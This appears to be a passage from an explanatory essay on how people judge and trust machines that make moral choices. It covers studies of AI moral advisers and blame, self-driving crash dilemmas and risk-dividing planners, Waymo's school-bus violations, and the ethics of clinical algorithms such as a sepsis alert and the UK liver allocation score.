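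Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that respecting the patient's wishes may make the robot acceptable. This is sensible, but the patient asked to die in all four versions, so it doesn't explain why the gap would close in only one. They call their studies exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

### When the machine only advises

Bigman and Gray found that most people would let a machine advise a doctor. They asked 100 participants who should decide about a patient's surgery. Sixty-four chose the doctor with advice from the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the machine alone.

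Laakasuo and colleagues found that people approved less of turning off life support when an AI was involved, even if a human doctor reviewed the AI's recommendation and made the final decision. The experiments varied who made the recommendation and who made the decision, and approval was highest when both were human. The pattern appeared in Finnish and English-speaking samples, and again in a larger experiment with 1,154 people.

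The two results may not conflict, because the alternatives were different. HealthComp advised Dr Jones, who would otherwise have decided alone, whereas the AI in the life-support stories replaced a senior physician. Someone can consistently prefer a doctor with a computer to a doctor alone, and two doctors to a doctor with a computer. The questions also differed. Bigman and Gray asked people to choose who should decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked them to judge a decision already made. Bigman and Gray also urge caution about their own result.

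This suggests that hospital patients may welcome software as a second opinion but object if it replaces a consultant. They presumably accept a doctor who uses software advice only if the doctor really checks it, and experiments on people who follow machine advice give reason to doubt that doctors always do.

### Blame

People may also judge a machine differently after it has acted. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike that would kill terrorists planning a suicide bombing but might also kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body then either launches or cancels the strike. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame the pilot or machine deserved.

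Of the participants asked about the drone, 51% gave explanations that denied it could be a moral agent, for example that it was only a machine. So did 29% of those asked about the AI. Malle and colleagues left these people out of the analysis, so the remaining results describe only people who were willing to judge a machine morally. The exclusion is reasonable for a comparison of blame, but it removed people who had reached something close to Ryan's position on their own.

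Those people applied the same norm to the pilot, the AI and the drone. In follow-up experiments, about 83% thought the pilot should launch, compared with 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone. Participants generally assigned more blame for cancelling than for launching, but in the first experiment this difference was about 14 points larger for the pilot than for the machines.

Malle and colleagues think that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, carrying out an approved plan by launching and going against it by cancelling. Machines seemed more independent, so people excused them less for launching and criticized them less for cancelling. When a later story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5. This fits the explanation, although the drop was just short of statistical significance.

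People judge machines more harshly than humans in some cases but not in others. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But if the car and a human share control and both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the human more. Nobody yet has a good explanation for this reversal. People also seem less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they don't think the machine intended to.

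### Trusting a moral adviser

Some machines influence moral decisions by giving moral advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of reactions to such advisers, with 2,604 participants. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a crying baby will give them away. A *utilitarian* adviser, who judges actions by the overall good they do, recommends smothering the baby. Another adviser says that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Some participants read that the advisers were human experts, and others read that they were AI systems.

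People trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI. They also distrusted utilitarian advisers of both kinds in cases like the baby's, where killing one person is the means of saving the rest. Part of this distrust came from disagreement with the advice, but some remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for participants' own opinions. In other cases, a death was only a side effect of saving more people, as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from a crowded room. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in these cases, and overall they trusted utilitarian advisers more than non-utilitarian ones. After adjusting for agreement, however, the analysis showed less trust in the utilitarian advisers.

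Participants expected AI to be utilitarian and were more surprised when it wasn't. In the second study, human advisers also lost more trust than AI advisers did when they recommended a killing, after controlling for agreement. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could be useful for raising options that people avoid mentioning for fear of looking callous.

Agreeing with an AI once raised participants' expectations of future agreement less than agreeing with a human once did. They seem to have suspected that the AI's good advice was a fluke, which is sensible if they didn't know why the AI had given it.

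How much a machine's apparent morality matters depends on its job, as the earlier contrast between killer drones and map software suggests. Everett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust more strongly for automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. If that holds generally, publishing better accuracy figures will do more to win acceptance for a robotaxi than for a weapon.

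### What people say and what they do

People who say they distrust a machine may still follow its advice. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but both kinds of adviser changed their minds by similar amounts. Myers and Everett describe an experiment in which advice written by ChatGPT affected how acceptable people found it to sacrifice one person to save several. The advice had the same effect when it was labelled as coming from a human adviser.

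One reason may be that a question about trust concerns the adviser, whereas someone who changes their mind may be responding to the argument, which can be good even if a machine wrote it. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Everett and colleagues cite other work in which AI moral advice persuaded people without offering good reasons.

Conversely, people often say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Self-interest matters too. People are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it, and in a dice game they were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm.

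Everett and colleagues warn against treating use as evidence of public trust or acceptance. Doctors on a ward may follow nearly all of a program's recommendations because they trust it, or because they are too busy to check them. Even if most patients say in a survey that they would never accept a computer's advice, many of them may do so when they are ill and want to go home.

### The limits of imagined machines

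The experiments by Bigman and Gray, Malle and colleagues, Laakasuo and colleagues, and Myers and Everett all used imagined cases. The 2025 studies show that the reluctance wasn't limited to 2018. But reactions to a robot doctor in 2051 or a made-up moral adviser can't show how people treat a system they already use, because they are only first impressions. A nurse who works with the same program every day may grow comfortable with it, or may discover faults that no story mentions. Everett and colleagues suggest that findings about older systems may become outdated, and recommend following people's attitudes over time.

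Stories also supply facts that people would normally have to guess. Participants knew that HealthComp was right 95% of the time, whereas Jason's parents would have to decide whether to believe the hospital's figure. Participants also had nothing to lose, and Bigman and Gray ask whether people would answer differently if their own child's life were at stake.

The wording of the question matters too. Bonnefon and colleagues note that people may give one answer when asked what a self-driving car should do and another when asked what they would want as its passenger, which is a problem for surveys on whom a car should spare. Bigman and Gray tested only moral decisions, so their results alone can't show whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular or also to machines making other decisions, such as choosing a holiday. However, Everett and colleagues cite other studies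 in which people objected more to machines making moral decisions than to machines making other kinds.

Finally, an average can hide the views of the people with the most at stake. Bonnefon and colleagues report growing evidence that groups who fear biased human decisions may be the least opposed to machines. The parole computer's score of 1.80 came from a general online sample. A prisoner who expects a prejudiced committee might well choose the computer, without knowing whether it had learned from that committee's past decisions.

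## Which moral choices do self-driving vehicles make?

A self-driving car affects who is in danger whenever it changes speed, follows another vehicle or shifts position within its lane, and its designers have to decide how it does these things. Discussions of what the car should do often begin instead with rare emergencies in which it can't avoid killing somebody and its software determines who dies. Surveys about these emergencies have attracted far more attention than routine driving decisions. They show what people think should matter in a crash, but they are much less useful for building a car.

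### The crash dilemma

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) report in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* that people approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) infer that carmakers have an incentive to put passengers first. Pedestrians and cyclists could then bear more of the risk, although they had no say in the purchase.

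A larger team that included all three researchers turned the dilemma into an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Players saw 13 accidents in a session and clicked on the outcome they preferred for each.

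The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The team estimated the effect of each factor by averaging over the others. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young in roughly three choices out of four. The other strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

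Preferences varied between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in another group that included most of Latin America. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally. The players chose to take part, so they don't represent any country's population.

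### Equal treatment

The game offered no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this had produced some of the results, as they explain in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, how designers should program cars. About half had to choose which group to kill, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those with the extra option wanted cars to treat men and women equally.

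The Moral Machine team replied that the extra option, equal treatment, was attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing, and that the same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that did mention killing. In that version, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. Obeying the law was the exception, as 53.1% would spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

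The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant treating both groups equally, and it was the most common choice for gender and fitness. Players also favoured equality for social status, although their choices in the game had favoured high-status characters. For age, their slider answers still clearly favoured saving the young.

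Both sides' evidence therefore indicates that most people, if given the chance to say so, don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. The evidence on age is less clear. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people to be treated equally. Each slider started at a position based on the player's choices in the game, which may have shifted answers towards favouring the young, but the pattern was similar among players who had moved the age slider. Bigman and Gray's samples were more representative, so they are probably the better guide to what the public would say if asked directly about age. Neither method shows how people would react after a car had killed a child.

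### Why dilemmas make poor tests

Machine-learning researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, which is a dataset and a way of scoring programs on it. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticizes proposals to use crash dilemmas as benchmarks. Under these proposals, software would score well if it made the same choices as most survey respondents. Three members of the Moral Machine team helped write one such proposal, which would automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes.

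LaCroix objects that scoring software this way uses survey data in place of moral facts. The score measures how closely the software agrees with the average respondent, who may be wrong. A car that copied the players' preference for saving executives over homeless people would score higher for doing so.

Dilemmas also supply facts that a car would have to work out. The player knows who will die in each outcome, whereas a car has only estimates, which may be badly wrong. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix recounts that the software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software never had to choose between two lives, and no score on crash dilemmas would have exposed the morally important assumption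 it made about where people walk.

Dilemmas are still useful for learning which considerations people accept. Someone who would save five people over one, but not an executive over a homeless person, thinks that numbers should count and status should not. Governments can also use dilemmas to learn which of their rules may be unpopular. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children under rules that give them no special status. They add that societies need to agree on rules for these cases, however rare. That is reasonable, but a public survey can't show what any particular car's priorities are. It can help a company predict whether people will accept a car's priorities, and so trust it morally, but it can't show whether the car deserves that trust.

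### Dividing risk in ordinary traffic

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a van approaches in the other lane. Moving further out gives the cyclist more room but brings the car's passengers closer to the van. Waiting behind the cyclist is safer for everyone but takes longer. A crash is unlikely whatever the car does. But if a narrower gap raises the chance of hitting the cyclist from one in a million to two in a million, a fleet that overtakes 10 million cyclists will hit about ten more.

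People have fairly consistent views about these choices. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment in which participants positioned a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle of the lane gave the lowest total risk of an accident, and participants chose it when both vehicles carried the same number of people. When the numbers differed, they moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people. They accepted a higher chance of a crash because fewer people were likely to be hurt in one.

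Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared how almost 11,000 participants in eight countries would divide traffic risk. The participants' preferences were strikingly similar across countries, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimize the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine results, by contrast, differed between countries. One reason may be that Krügel and Uhl's questions did not require participants to condemn anyone to death. If so, designers may find it easier to get agreement on ordinary driving, where cars make nearly all their choices, than on crash dilemmas.

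Agreement among survey participants doesn't amount to consent from the people at risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. When a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist, the cyclist is exposed, the passenger saves time, and the company earns the fare and decides how much room to leave. Hansson recommends asking whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure, and whether those people have the relevant information. Here the company benefits, and the cyclist probably doesn't know what gap the software allows.

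### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built a program that makes the division of risk explicit. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, based partly on whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any paths.
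4. The car follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, and the program starts again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The program calculates the probability from its predictions of where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the likelihood of a serious injury, based on US crash data. It depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether someone is inside a vehicle. Mass makes a great difference. If a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 100 kg at a closing speed of 20 mph, the formula gives a change in speed of 19 mph for the cyclist and 1 mph for the car. The model leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

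The maximum acceptable risk stops the car from taking a dangerous path just because it is quick. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. When every path exceeds the limit, the program compares them by risk alone, ignoring travel time and comfort.

Its risk cost has separate terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off person. The total-risk term is the average risk across road users, and the equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. These aims can conflict, as an invented example with three paths past a cyclist shows. The figures are expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity.

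| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Worst-off person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0 |

A designer who wants the least total risk will pick path A, which exposes the cyclist to seven times as much expected harm as the passenger. One who wants to protect the worst-off person will pick B, and one who wants equal risk will pick C, even though C is worse than B for both people. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality, because the passenger's extra danger does not seem to benefit the cyclist, who is in more danger too.

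Combining the aims helps, but the result depends on their weights. If the average risk, the difference in risk and the worst-off person's risk have equal weight, A scores 0.170, B 0.105 and C 0.110, so the car takes B, which has the lowest score. If the difference in risk has more than 1.5 times the weight of each other term, the car takes C. A designer who increased that weight to be fair to cyclists could therefore put the cyclist in more danger. Rejecting any path that is worse for everyone than another path would prevent this. The car would take A only if the average risk had more than 14 times the weight of each other term.

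The example simplifies the worst-off term. Geisslinger and colleagues base theirs on the greatest harm a collision could cause, however unlikely the collision is. Suppose path A carries a 10% chance of a crash that would do the cyclist 0.7 units of harm, and path B a 5% chance of one that would do 1.0. The cyclist's expected harm is 0.07 on A and 0.05 on B, as in the table. But if these are the worst possible crashes, their term favours A, because its crash would be less severe. That may suit someone who fears death far more than injury, but it can also make a car avoid a very remote danger by taking a path with a much more likely one.

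Expected harm has a weakness as a measure, because it is the same for a 10% chance of killing one person as for a 1% chance of killing each of ten people. Many people would think the first is worse because it puts one person in so much danger. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* therefore suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

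The planner also has a responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The weight never falls to zero. Drivers of motor vehicles bear some responsibility just for bringing a heavy machine onto the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But they concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and that software may not be able to tell them apart.

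Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving its ethical principles equal weights. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those for pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while those for the car were similar. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, other road users as a whole suffered similar harm under these two planners, which the researchers attributed to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

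The tests don't show which weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on them, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims are hard to reconcile, because if owners could set the weights, many would presumably protect themselves, and the 2016 dilemma would return. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, raised a more basic objection. As later researchers summarize it, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and some of them can directly oppose one another. The three paths confirm that the principles can conflict, but this may be less damaging than it sounds, because people who care about both fairness and total harm face the same conflict. A program with visible weights at least lets others see how its designers resolved it.

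### Later planners

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same three terms in a system that learns by trial and error. In a simulator based on real traffic recorded in six US cities, the software earns rewards for making progress and learns to maximize them while keeping a separate measure of the risk it creates below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the training repeats them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the system reduced risk more than their comparison methods did while still driving well.

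Some of the system's priorities are set by its rewards rather than its ethical terms, so an inspector who read only the ethical terms would miss them. Reaching the destination earns 25 points. Hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road. These equal penalties don't mean that the finished system treats the two outcomes as equally bad, because the separate risk cost also discourages crashes. The simulation also made pedestrians easier to predict than they really are, because it estimated their future positions by adding random error to the paths they actually followed.

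People may also see the same danger differently. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car that overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in front. The self-driving car's sensors track the other vehicle closely, so its software calculates a low risk. But the other driver has barely seen the car and may be unable to predict what it will do. A collision may also harm one side much more than the other.

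Their planner therefore estimates the risk from each side. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a version that counted only the car's risk with one that counted everyone's. Counting everyone's raised the car's risk by about 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by about 8.4% to 22.3%. A third version, which considered only other road users, put the car in significantly more danger without consistently making the others much safer. Passengers may accept a small increase in risk more readily than complete self-sacrifice, but the simulations can't show this.

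These percentages refer to the planner's risk estimates, not to crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models for predicting it are at an early stage. Their planner minimizes a combined total and does not separately protect the person who is worst off, so it would take path A in the invented example.

Published planners like these offer better grounds for moral trust than a good driving record does, because anyone who can read the code can check whether a cyclist's injury counts as much as a passenger's. In Danks's terms, they can begin to understand why the machine acts as it does. But performance trust needs evidence from real roads, and a simulation in which nobody reacts to the car provides little evidence of how it would drive there.

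### What German law decides

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for crash dilemmas. As Awad and colleagues describe them, Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether designers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save more. The commission also wrote that those who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Under this principle, a car that can't stop should not save its passengers by driving into someone on the pavement.

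Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing lives by personal features binding. The ban applies to a car's software when a danger to human lives is unavoidable. It conflicts with the Moral Machine players' preference for sparing the young but matches what Bigman and Gray's participants said they wanted.

A sensible reading of the ban would still let cars recognize children. A car that slows near a school because a child may run out uses age to predict what someone will do, not to decide whose life matters more. This distinction is harder to maintain for the responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' model. The model does not use age, so a nine-year-old who breaks a traffic rule by running into the road could lose as much protection as an adult who did the same. Most people would excuse the child, but software can make that allowance only if it takes age into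 account.

The ban on considering personal features also rarely affects ordinary driving. All three paths in the example comply with it, because none depends on who the cyclist is. The more general safety rules don't determine which path to take either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the German ordinance on autonomous vehicles uses "risk" ambiguously. Some passages seem to require no risk at all, and others only the absence of unreasonable risk. No moving car can meet the first standard, and the second depends on what counts as reasonable. German law is therefore clearest about rare emergencies and leaves designers to decide much of how risk is divided in everyday driving.

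### Injury rates and school buses

The most direct evidence of safety for robotaxis that already carry passengers is how often they crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's published rates of injury and property-damage crashes per mile are much lower than the benchmarks for human drivers. Such comparisons are fair only if the human drivers used similar roads in similar conditions and both counts include the same kinds of crash. People don't report many minor collisions, which can make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a large difference in injuries is still good evidence for performance trust.

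The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before a standard test could show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Showing how much safer the fleet is takes far more driving, and according to the 2026 review, strong claims about fatal crashes require billions of miles. Companies also keep changing their software, so some of the data would come from versions no longer in use.

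A low overall injury rate can also hide how a fleet divides risk among road users. Suppose that human drivers injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over some distance, while a robotaxi fleet injures 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 60%, but pedestrian injuries fall by only 25%. Pedestrians are still better off, so it would be odd to reject the robotaxis for that reason alone, but they might reasonably ask whether the designers could have done more for them. Separate rates for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists would help to answer that, though a difference might reflect how easy each group is to detect rather than how much weight the software gives it.

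Injury rates can also miss Waymo's violations near school buses, which began before the January 2026 incident in Austin. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were disobeying traffic laws near the buses. In December, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, in the form of a software update. The fault could make a car slow down or stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and then drive past it. Waymo said the update had reached all the affected cars by mid-November, but according to Claims Journal, most of the incidents happened after November. NHTSA's November 2026 recall query will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

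The school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. These 25 violations show that the cars sometimes failed at a task with a clear rule, which is a reason for less performance trust around school buses, however good the cars' overall injury rate is. They don't show that the cars are worse at this than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, because nobody can calculate a violation rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

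The case's implications for moral trust depend on why the car drove on. A car that stops and then drives on may have failed to detect the stop arm, or its software may treat the bus as an obstacle to pass once the way looks clear, rather than as a sign that children may cross. The second explanation would be more worrying because, as in Danks's example of the ball, the software would not account for the reason behind the rule. An update that only made the car wait longer could reduce violations without correcting this.

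The recall also affects trust in the company. Waymo's statement that every affected car had received the update may be accurate, but parents needed to know whether the updated cars would stay stopped while children crossed.

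## Which moral choices are built into clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support usually advises rather than acts, so clinicians can reject a bad recommendation before it harms anyone, though they sometimes follow it. But other people have already decided what the software predicts, which mistakes matter most, how high a risk must be to trigger an alert and how to rank the options, and the clinician sees only the resulting number or list.

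### One alert on one ward

A program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might be designed to find everyone on a hospital ward who urgently needs antibiotics. Hospital records don't show who those patients are, but they do contain diagnoses, transfers to intensive care and deaths. If the designers train the program to predict diagnoses, it will tend to miss the kinds of patients that doctors missed. If they train it to predict deaths, it may give a low score to someone who would survive but lose a foot.

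Suppose the program gives one patient a 15% chance of sepsis. Whether he should get antibiotics depends on a threshold that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived in 1975. Let *b* be the benefit of treating a sick patient and *h* the harm of treating a healthy one. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

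which rearranges to

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10% and the patient gets antibiotics. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20% and he doesn't.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of benefit to harm that a cutoff implies. The discharge program that sent a pneumonia patient home at 3% had a cutoff of 5%, which implies that the benefit of keeping a patient who would have become dangerously ill is 19 times the harm of keeping one unnecessarily. The hospital may never have considered that ratio, but its cutoff makes sense only if the ratio is about right.

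An invented ward of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, shows what moving the threshold does.

| Alert threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases caught | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 90 | 210 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 75 | 125 | 25 |

The lower threshold catches 15 more cases but causes 85 more false alarms. If the benefit of catching a case is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the 15 extra cases outweigh up to 135 false alarms, so the lower threshold is better. If it is four times the harm, they outweigh only up to 60, so the higher threshold is better. More accurate software would leave fewer patients between the two thresholds, but someone would still have to decide about them.

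Using one threshold for the whole ward also ignores differences between patients. Suppose the patient has weak kidneys, and antibiotics would do him twice the usual harm. Even on the more cautious weighting, his threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%, and he should not get them. Some of the harm of a false alarm also falls on other people, such as the patient in the next bed who waits while a nurse deals with it. The formula adds up these harms as if one person bore them all, which is itself a moral assumption.

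### Predicting cost instead of need

The choice of what to predict can do more damage than a badly placed threshold. The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. It predicted each patient's health care costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients with higher costs are sicker.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked the program's scores against patients' records at a large academic hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients and didn't use race as an input. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black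 patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced their measure of bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires providers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The rule covers discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, so it doesn't cover every bad choice of prediction target. For example, a program that predicted cost could still neglect anyone who was sick but cheap to treat.

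The 2019 study is now a standard reference for computer scientists. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that what a program predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs. Their own example is a program that predicted something much closer to what its designers wanted.

### Who gets the next liver

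About 700 people are waiting for a liver transplant in the UK at any time, and 69 died waiting in one recent year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients. Since March 2018, a program has ranked patients across the country for many donated livers.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the scheme to a working group that began in November 2013. The group was to find the system that gave the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The obvious options were to rank patients by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), by utility (how long they would live with one) or by benefit (the difference between the two). *The evolution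 of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths and maximised life years. The simulation could show which ranking best met the group's aims, but not whether those were the right aims. Neither aim, for example, took account of how ill people felt while they waited.

For each available liver, the program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for everyone who might receive it. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

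The score operates within rules that people wrote by hand. Patients in immediate danger come first, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a local centre, which picks the recipient. The program also randomly assigns about 10% of the livers that reach the scoring stage to a separate list for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 491 livers allocated this way, out of 4,910. The 10% is a value choice, and because it is a single published number, anyone can argue that it should be higher or lower.

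### Five years

The score counts only the first five years after the calculation. An invented example shows what this does.

| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain 18 more years than the older one, but the score ranks the older one first.

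Real predictions show the same pattern. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of seven patient organisations quotes a 2024 modelling study of patients assessed in Edinburgh. The patients aged 60 or over were about as ill as those aged 25 to 49 on the standard scales. The program predicted that, without a transplant, the older patients would typically live 263 days and the younger ones 861. With a transplant, the predictions were almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because neither could exceed five years. The typical score was therefore nearly twice as high for the older group.

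Narayanan and colleagues point out that predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for almost everyone, so this half of the calculation barely affects the ranking. They conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need.

The designers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would undercount the years a young person stood to gain. It added that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". Better data could fix the undercounting, but it is a moral question whether a 30-year-old has a stronger claim than a 65-year-old who would gain the same number of years.

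Counting for longer might also help the youngest patients less than the example suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with patients who didn't. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 upwards. These averages also exclude survival beyond a fixed time, so they leave out some of the years that the young would gain. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than the transplant. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a longer period would simply reverse the ranking by age.

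There is a respectable argument for letting younger patients wait. If the 30-year-old can survive for three years and the 65-year-old for only one, offering the first liver to the older patient might save both, but only if the younger patient reaches the top of the list in time. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". In the Edinburgh model, the barrier was slightly less absolute. Many younger patients needed extremely severe disease before an offer became likely, while some older patients could be likely to get one when they were too well to qualify for the waiting list.

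The newspaper's investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override it, she had no way to appeal, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how much her age counted against her by using a web calculator for the score that a surgeon's team had built.

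### Has the score saved lives?

The strongest defence of offering livers by transplant benefit is that fewer people die waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the time of listing improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

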